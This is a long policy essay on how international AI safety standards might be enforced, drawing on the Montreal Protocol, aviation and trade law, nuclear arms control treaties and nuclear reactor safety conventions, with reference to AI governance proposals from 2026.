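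The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them in 1993. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and it lost more each time another country joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

Such a ban can lead more countries to join an agreement. Suppose a country earns 10 units a year from exporting AI services, and complying with a safety standard would cost it 4. If the members make up 30% of its export market, a ban costs it 3, so it stays out. If they make up 50%, the ban costs it 5, so it does better to join. Its joining then makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

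For AI, members could refuse to buy models or cloud services from companies in countries outside the agreement, but this would be harder than banning CFCs, which inspectors can find in a refrigerator. Members of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Software written by a banned model poses the same problem, because nothing in the code proves which model wrote it. Customs officers also can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

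The members would also have to do without whatever they banned. This was easier with CFCs because chemical companies were developing substitutes, but a group that excluded the United States would lose access to the best AI models. The United States and China could also rely on their large home markets if members stopped buying from them.

The trade ban was only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and a fund helped them with the cost from 1990. An AI agreement could similarly offer poorer countries computing power and training in return for joining.

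The Montreal Protocol has also dealt with a breach inside a great power. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries had reported ending production. A year later, another team traced at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply without anyone imposing sanctions. But Beijing would have far more reason to protect a frontier AI project than it had to protect a few makers of cheap foam.

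### Judging the regulator instead of the company

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international safety standards. Mexico failed in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and US airlines couldn't sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights as their own. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

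The FAA didn't have to inspect every Mexican aircraft, and it applied standards from a UN agency to which Mexico belongs. A similar scheme for AI could assess whether a country's testing body is competent and independent. If the body failed the assessment, that country's developers could keep selling their existing models abroad but couldn't launch new ones there.

Neither the United States nor China would pass an assessment modelled on the aviation one, because it requires a single regulator with both skilled staff and the power to act on their findings. The assessors would also need a standard to apply, and AI has nothing like the UN's aviation rules. The aviation penalty worked partly because Mexican airlines depend heavily on flights to the United States, whereas the United States and China depend far less on each other's AI customers.

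Other countries sometimes stop deferring to a powerful regulator. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the EU's aviation agency did so on March 12, and the United States followed on March 13.

Countries that accept each other's test results can impose a milder penalty by no longer accepting an offender's results. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials did not recognise the inspectors of all 28 countries then in the EU until July 2019. If they withdrew recognition from one country, its drug makers would face American inspections again.

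An AI developer whose test results lost recognition abroad would have to repeat the tests there. The threat to withdraw recognition is believable because the state carrying it out only has to run its own tests, but the penalty is small. The threat would probably work best within NAAIMES. The United States and China have no recognition to withdraw from each other because neither accepts the other's results.

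### Cutting off technology, and using force

In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 had agreed under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment. A government could similarly make access to chips or cloud services conditional on safety tests. Cutting off cloud services would be the better penalty, because a provider can do it within hours, while a buyer keeps the chips it already has.

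Cutting off access to American technology works against countries that need it. China has turned away American chips, so it has less to lose. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory cut off the American chip industry, but both depend on the United States for their security. A cut-off can also harm bystanders, as the Fable 5 shutdown did, and some of Anthropic's customers may now want a supplier whose service Washington can't shut off.

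In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can deter a state from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

Israel tried something similar in 1981, when it bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons programme. A state that lost a big data centre might likewise move its work to smaller sites that satellites miss. The United States and China could also retaliate much more heavily than Iraq, so neither would plausibly go to war over a skipped test. Force might deter an open bid for dominance, but it can't enforce most of a technical standard.

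### What trade law allows

A country that blocks foreign AI products on safety grounds could face a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation follows an international standard and serves an aim such as safety, WTO judges presume that it doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily unless the complaining country shows otherwise. They don't presume this when a government writes its own rule.

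American exporters have an interest in this system too. ANSI's *ITA Releases Infographic* (2026) reports a US government estimate that technical barriers notified to the WTO from 2016 to 2025 potentially affected 94.1% of American exports by value. The estimate does not measure how much trade the barriers prevented.

For AI, the agreement has two large gaps. It covers goods, such as chips and robots, but a model used over the internet is probably a service, and WTO rules on services give international standards much less weight. The agreement also recognizes a standard as international only if the body that wrote it is open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected a standard from a group that countries could join only by invitation. A limit on frontier models written by the G7 would probably fail for the same reason. A limit from ISO or IEC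 would be more likely to qualify, but neither has set one.

Governments can also justify their rules on security grounds. The agreement lists national security as a legitimate aim, and the WTO's main treaty on goods lets a state act as it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including in a war "or other emergency in international relations". Judges have tried to limit this exception. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell within it. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that calls its AI rule a security measure therefore faces little risk of WTO penalties.

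### Does high compliance mean that penalties are unnecessary?

States keep most of their treaties and rarely punish each other for breaking them. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that breaches mostly come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity, so helping states comply works better than threatening them.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States readily comply with a shallow treaty because they gain little by breaking it, so deeper treaties will need stronger enforcement.

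The two-state example shows the same pattern. The more a safety standard slows a state down, the more often a state that cuts safety alone will win. With e at 0.8, the penalties needed are:

| Chance that a lone cutter wins | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed at 50% detection | Penalty needed at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | None | None |
| 70% | 0.047 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.108 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
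| 90% | 0.169 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

Two states that trusted each other would comply with the standard in the first row without any threat of punishment, so their compliance would not show whether they would also obey the standard in the last row. Similarly, American and Chinese developers can both comply with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, without holding back any model.

The usual reply is that shallow agreements can become more demanding. The Montreal Protocol at first required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought the date forward to 1996. An AI agreement might start with incident reports and shared tests, then add limits once governments trusted the measurements.

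This is a good argument for starting small, but not for leaving out penalties, since the Montreal Protocol contained its trade ban from the beginning. Its members also had years to strengthen it, while AI models can change greatly between two rounds of talks. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested another route in 1998, in which a small group of committed states agrees on demanding terms and admits others later. This tends to produce a deeper agreement than admitting everyone at the start. For AI, it would probably mean starting without China and possibly without the United States, the two countries whose developers matter most.

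### The offer to the G7

Several AI executives proposed starting with democratic countries when they met the G7 leaders over lunch at Évian, France, on June 17, 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI first proposed a standards forum, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a US-led coalition, and Amodei wanted its chip trade to exclude China. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

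Two weeks later Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged the G7 to accept the offer, but argued that governments and civil society should help write the standards and that compliance should be mandatory (*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, Brookings, 2026). He was mainly concerned with how AI companies use their market power, but his argument about enforcement applies to safety too.

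One of Wheeler's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It can't fine countries, but it can blacklist them, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. His other model is the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. Semafor reports that at the lunch, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to a weaker model, the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations don't bind its members.

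The Financial Action Task Force shows that governments can impose economic costs on other states without a world regulator, though mainly on weaker ones. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but didn't blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's requests. An AI blacklist would be similarly hard to use against the United States or China.

Some governments have since moved in Wheeler's direction. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The G7 has been more cautious. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement after the October 20 meeting of digital ministers mentioned a high-level expert group as an option.

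AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea for the companies' own body to Hassabis and says it is modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that faced a fine could leave the new body. If Congress made membership a condition of selling frontier models in the United States, the body could also punish foreign developers that wanted American customers.

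## What arms control shows about agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades preparing for nuclear war with each other, yet they signed treaties limiting their nuclear missiles without a world regulator forcing them to. Their record is an obvious place to look for ways the United States and China might agree to limit AI.

Treaties like these are exceptions. Coe and Vaynman studied the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in those settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Governments tried to negotiate in every one and mostly failed. The settings aren't a random sample, but bad luck probably doesn't explain failure on that scale.

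The table sets out five cases, with the missile treaties on separate lines:

| Agreement | What it limited | How members checked | Who could punish | What each side gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (proposal only) | All military use of atomic energy | A UN authority with inspectors | Security Council, with no veto | An end to the American monopoly, in return for Soviet openness |
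| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons outside five states | International inspectors | Security Council, with a veto | The five kept their weapons; the rest got civilian technology and safer neighbours |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Security Council, with a veto | Rivals promised to give up the same weapon |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Inspections of stockpiles and factories | Members, by suspending rights; Security Council | The same, plus freer trade in chemicals |
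| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspections | The other side, by leaving | The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites, inspections and data exchange | The other side, by leaving | A cap on the rival's forces and a close view of them |

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

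In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a State Department report that concluded inspections alone would not be enough. The report proposed that a UN authority own all the world's bomb material and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread across several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

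Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN, made its terms tougher. The Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its resources. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, that the veto stay, and that each country punish violations under its own laws.

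Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have quit after the survey, keeping all its bombs and a list of Soviet uranium deposits. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both at the start. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed with little assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb.

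The veto hardly mattered, although the two sides argued about it a great deal. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have responded without a UN vote, even by going to war.

Ten countries backed the Baruch Plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, while many American officials expected the US nuclear monopoly to last. One US war plan assumed the monopoly would probably hold until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

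An AI agreement would face the same problem over who concedes first. If China had to declare its data centres before the United States accepted any limit, the United States could get the list and then refuse to accept one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study that concluded that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China has similar grounds for suspicion while the United States restricts its access to chips.

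### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats its members unequally. Five states may keep nuclear weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while the other members promise never to acquire any.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those other members aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. For the treaty's first two decades, they mostly went where governments had told them the material was. Iraq took advantage of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a research complex they had been visiting for years.

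The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of secret enrichment. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

Iraq also shows that inspections can fail even after a state has stopped cheating. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and Saddam Hussein feared for his life. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A neutral inspectorate can avoid the conflict between transparency and security only if the inspected state believes the inspectorate is neutral.

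Detecting a violation hasn't always been enough to stop it. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions haven't made it disarm.

The treaty is now under strain. Its members' review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language about Iran's nuclear ambitions. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. A government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors may well take those attacks into account. Goodman (2026), in *The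 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022. However, inspections don't depend on an agreed text and have continued in most countries through all three failures.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. But the treaty is still the strongest evidence that rivals can jointly keep a dangerous technology from spreading.

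### Two bans on weapons, one with inspections

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons both ban a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical one has inspectors.

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments couldn't prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and the Russian government admitted it in 1992.

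Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol with inspections in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the OPCW. It verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, ending with the last of the American stockpile in July 2023. It also inspects private factories that handle chemicals with military uses. Companies can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, as long as inspectors can still confirm what the plant makes.

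The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The industry had helped design the inspections and stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members.

Syria tested the convention's powers. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back, and its forces used chemical weapons again. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation in 2017. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the search for the remaining weapons made little progress until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

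AI has more in common with biology than with chemistry. A model, like a germ, is easy to copy from a single sample, and a chip, like a fermenter, has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The biological convention is therefore probably the closer precedent for a ban on dangerous models, but its members couldn't agree on inspections. The chemical convention is a more encouraging precedent for inspecting private companies, since international inspectors have visited their factories under it for almost thirty years.

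### Missiles from INF to New START

The INF Treaty nearly failed over inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It had devised a sensor for the factory's exit that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman credit these changes with making the treaty possible.

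New START used a similar method. An American inspector at a Russian missile base could pick a missile, and the Russians would open its nose to show how many warheads it carried, with covers over the warheads to hide their design. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, five years after accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later said the tests had begun in 2008, but Russia denied the accusation. The five-year delay fits a complaint by the American think tank NIPP (2026) that Washington tends to play down violations to protect the arms control process. Missile inspections had also stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned range, which gave Washington another reason to leave. An AI agreement between two countries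 could break down in the same way if a third caught up.

New START declined more gradually. The two governments extended it in 2021 for five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. By then the pandemic had halted inspections, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. For the first time in decades, no treaty limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, Russia was still complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp,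 2026).

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it had no timetable. But Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may mean that China is slightly more willing to negotiate, or may mean nothing.

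### Limits on things that inspectors can count

The agreements that worked best covered large objects that were slow to build. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. The same governments couldn't agree on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces. They limited missile launchers in SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made launchers much easier to count.

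AI chips are the nearest equivalent to battleships. An inspectorate could rely on their concentrated supply, much as the IAEA relies on the scarcity of bomb material.

The amount of material needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, unlike the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given capability. For decades, the IAEA has used a benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that amount fell by a factor of three each year, the slowest of the estimates that Barnett cites for AI training, inspectors would be looking for less than a kilogram after three years.

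Negotiators can limit the wrong thing even when the objects are easy to count. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and engineers were already learning to put several warheads on one missile. Some American missiles soon carried three warheads and some Soviet missiles carried ten, and both arsenals grew despite the treaty. A limit on training computation could similarly miss improvements made to a model after training.

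Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the wars could also have controlled aircraft and tanks by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could easily have spotted violations, but nobody was willing to give up civilian vehicles. Switching off AI chips would be similarly easy to check, but civilians would already lose a lot, and that loss is growing.

### Parity or a shared fear

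SALT I came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, so a freeze favoured neither side much. China has little reason to accept equal treatment today. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. If all three accepted a limit of 1,000, China could build almost 400 more while the others each gave up over 4,000, which neither would do. If all three instead froze their arsenals, China would stay far behind. Trump says the Chinese have offered to stop building if the United States gives up 2,000.

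How unequal the United States and China are in AI depends on what an agreement limits. The United States has about five times China's known computing power, so it would have to give up four-fifths of its total under an equal cap at China's present level. But the two countries' best models are only months apart, and a test that every new model must pass wouldn't require either country to give up computing power. In terms of parity, a safety standard for models is a better prospect than a cap on computing power.

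Rivals can also agree when they both fear a third party. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The NPT fits this well, since neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping advanced hacking tools and biological weapons away from terrorists and criminals. But a rule against spreading dangerous models would restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese developers publish more of their weights.

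### Giving up something of little value

States find it easier to give up weapons they don't need. Chemical weapons, for example, are of limited use against a well-equipped army. The INF Treaty removed a class of missiles, but both sides kept longer-range ones that could hit the same targets. However, two governments can value the same weapon very differently, as the Soviet biological programme shows.

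How much a state gives up also affects how closely its rival has to monitor it. Under a limit of 1,550 warheads, a state that hid 50 extra would exceed the limit by about 3%. If every state had disarmed, the same 50 would make it the only nuclear power. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a ban needs closer monitoring than a generous limit. For AI, this counts against a full pause. A state would gain far more from a secret project during a pause than during a race under a safety standard, so inspectors would have to be much surer of finding it.

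Both governments expect AI to strengthen their armies and economies, so they are unlikely to see frontier models as weapons they can do without. They might more easily accept a rule restricting public release, because each could keep its dangerous models for its own use. The NPT similarly let its five nuclear states keep their weapons. Such a rule would reduce misuse by outsiders but do little about an accident inside a developer's data centre.

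Two rivals can want the same agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several of them together in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An American official might support an AI standard to slow China down, while a Chinese official supports it to prevent accidents. The two countries could then sign it, but the American might stop supporting it once China had slowed.

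### Support at home

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate votes for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the chemical industry supported, got 74 of 100 votes in 1997. Two years later the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48.

The need for support at home can also spoil a proposal before the other side sees it. Truman chose Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him, although Baruch knew little about atomic energy. Baruch then toughened the plan, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's.

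AI companies have a harder choice than the chemical companies did. Chemical companies didn't depend on selling nerve gas, so the ban required little of them beyond inspections and paperwork. A limit on frontier models would restrict the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule that required tests and incident reports but rarely blocked a model would be closer to the chemical weapons ban, and some developers already support such rules.

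### The case that the analogy misleads

Critics of the comparison with nuclear arms control can cite other differences besides the difficulty of counting software. Governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead AI development. Nuclear power also had little economic value when diplomats tried to control it, while businesses worldwide already use AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that only some countries have, and that international organisations often resist letting companies participate directly.

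Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw lessons from the nuclear case, list several of these differences. The one that most weakens the comparison may be that additional nuclear weapons eventually stop making a state more secure. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can stop building them. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, and a state that believes a lead will keep growing will not see any level of capability as a safe place to stop.

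Leaders also knew what they feared, because they had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. The worst AI accidents, by contrast, are still hypothetical, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

These objections are strong against copying a nuclear treaty for AI, but weaker against borrowing particular methods, such as the INF sensor, which revealed one fact about a missile and kept the rest secret. Confidential testing of AI models works on the same principle.

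### The case that rivals can agree anyway

Hostility between Washington and Beijing doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, which Soviet ships used, and signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks later. Soviet troops were still fighting American-backed rebels in Afghanistan when Washington and Moscow agreed on the INF Treaty.

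The United States and China also have more to lose from a breakdown than the superpowers did, because they trade much more with each other. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the powers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems, knew less about each other and had a more zero-sum relationship than today's great powers. US-China relations have been turbulent since then, but the comparison still seems right.

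The agreements probably helped, too. Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties may have kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Much of the reduction came after the Soviet Union collapsed, but treaties let each side confirm that the other was cutting too.

Weisiger (2024) stresses in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that rivals have to be willing to talk. China met the United States for nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States broke off its nuclear dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI agreement would be vulnerable to the same disputes.

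Lack of time weakens the case for optimism about AI agreements more than hostility does. The United States and the Soviet Union took 17 years to get from the Baruch Plan to the test ban, 26 to reach SALT I, and 41 to agree on the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty. In that time they built tens of thousands of warheads and came close to war over Cuba. If AI capabilities keep improving at their present speed, the United States and China will have far less time to learn from their mistakes.

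## What nuclear safety shows about shared technical standards

Much of an AI safety standard would deal with accidents, so the rules for nuclear reactors are a closer match than arms treaties, which limit what states build on purpose. Private companies run some reactors and governments run others, the rules go into engineering detail, and no country gains from a meltdown at one of its own reactors. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the main treaty on reactor safety.

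Nuclear engineers also have a measurable limit. An advisory group to the IAEA set a target for existing reactors of no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. To estimate a plant's risk, engineers multiply the chances of each failure in a chain. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators all fail in one such case in 1,000, and its staff then fail to restore power in time in one case in ten. The yearly risk from that chain is

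0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 years. The engineers then add up all the chains they can think of.

Experience has been worse than the target. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and five have had major meltdowns, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures underestimates the risk when one event can cause several of them. Nuclear engineers can at least discover such errors by checking their estimates against the operating record, but AI developers have no comparable record.

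### The IAEA's two jobs

States accept the IAEA's weapons inspections under binding agreements, but the agency has much less power over safety. It writes detailed safety standards, but they bind a country only if it adopts them or accepts the agency's help with a project. Safety reviewers visit a plant only when the government invites them.

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" can confuse the agency's safety work with its safeguards against weapons development. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* offers the agency's safety system as a blueprint and credits it with "rigorous inspections", a description that fits the weapons safeguards better.

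The United States recently showed that a member can move away from an IAEA standard without any other country's consent. The IAEA's standards call for operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved to drop that principle. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the NRC's chairman argued that clear dose thresholds would replace vague expectations, and the change may be an improvement.

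### Rules that followed accidents

Three accidents led to most of the shared system:

| Accident | What followed | Time after the accident | What members have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), set up by US operators | 9 months | Let other operators' staff inspect their plants |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Early Notification | 5 months | Warn other states if radiation may cross a border |
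| Chernobyl, 1986 | World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | 3 years | Share experience and accept visits |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Maintain an independent regulator and report on safety |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Vienna Declaration | 4 years | Nothing legally binding |

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody passed the lesson on. The recommendations of the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, mostly concerned management, professionalism and learning from experience, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. American operators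 founded INPO partly to share lessons from one plant with all the others.

After Chernobyl, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout. Other governments wanted a duty to warn of accidents, and they agreed on one within months because it required very little of them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took longer to set up but was more surprising, since Soviet and Western operators founded it together in Moscow before the Cold War ended.

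The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) took seven expert meetings between 1992 and 1994. It required 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with a working reactor, before it could take effect. This kept the treaty from starting without many of the countries whose reactors it covered. A similar clause for AI would probably give the United States and China a veto each, because so few countries have frontier developers.

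### Reports without penalties

Every three years, each party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety reports on how it is meeting its obligations. The other parties send questions, and then all the parties meet to discuss the reports. A party that does badly faces criticism but no fine or sanction. NTI, which researches nuclear threats, calls the treaty an "incentive-based instrument". It took more than 20 years for all the parties to make their reports public, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*.

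In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed the parties to the Convention for its report *Nuclear Safety*. Most of those that replied found the Convention useful, and they particularly valued the duty to have a strong, independent regulator. A year later, the Fukushima disaster exposed Japan's failure to meet that duty. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the Convention requires countries to keep the two functions separate. Japan had been presenting reports to the other parties for more than a decade, but it created a separate regulator only in 2012.

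Larger incentives have achieved more. Before admitting Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, the European Union made them agree to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, and it helped pay for the closures. All eight had shut by the end of 2009.

Switzerland tried to tighten the Convention after Fukushima. Its amendment would have required designs that prevent long-term contamination outside the plant, and stated that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". Russia and the United States opposed it (Reuters, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Opponents argued that ratification would stall in national parliaments (The Japan Times, 2015). The United States also had the world's largest reactor fleet, and most of its reactors were decades old, so having to refit them could have been expensive.

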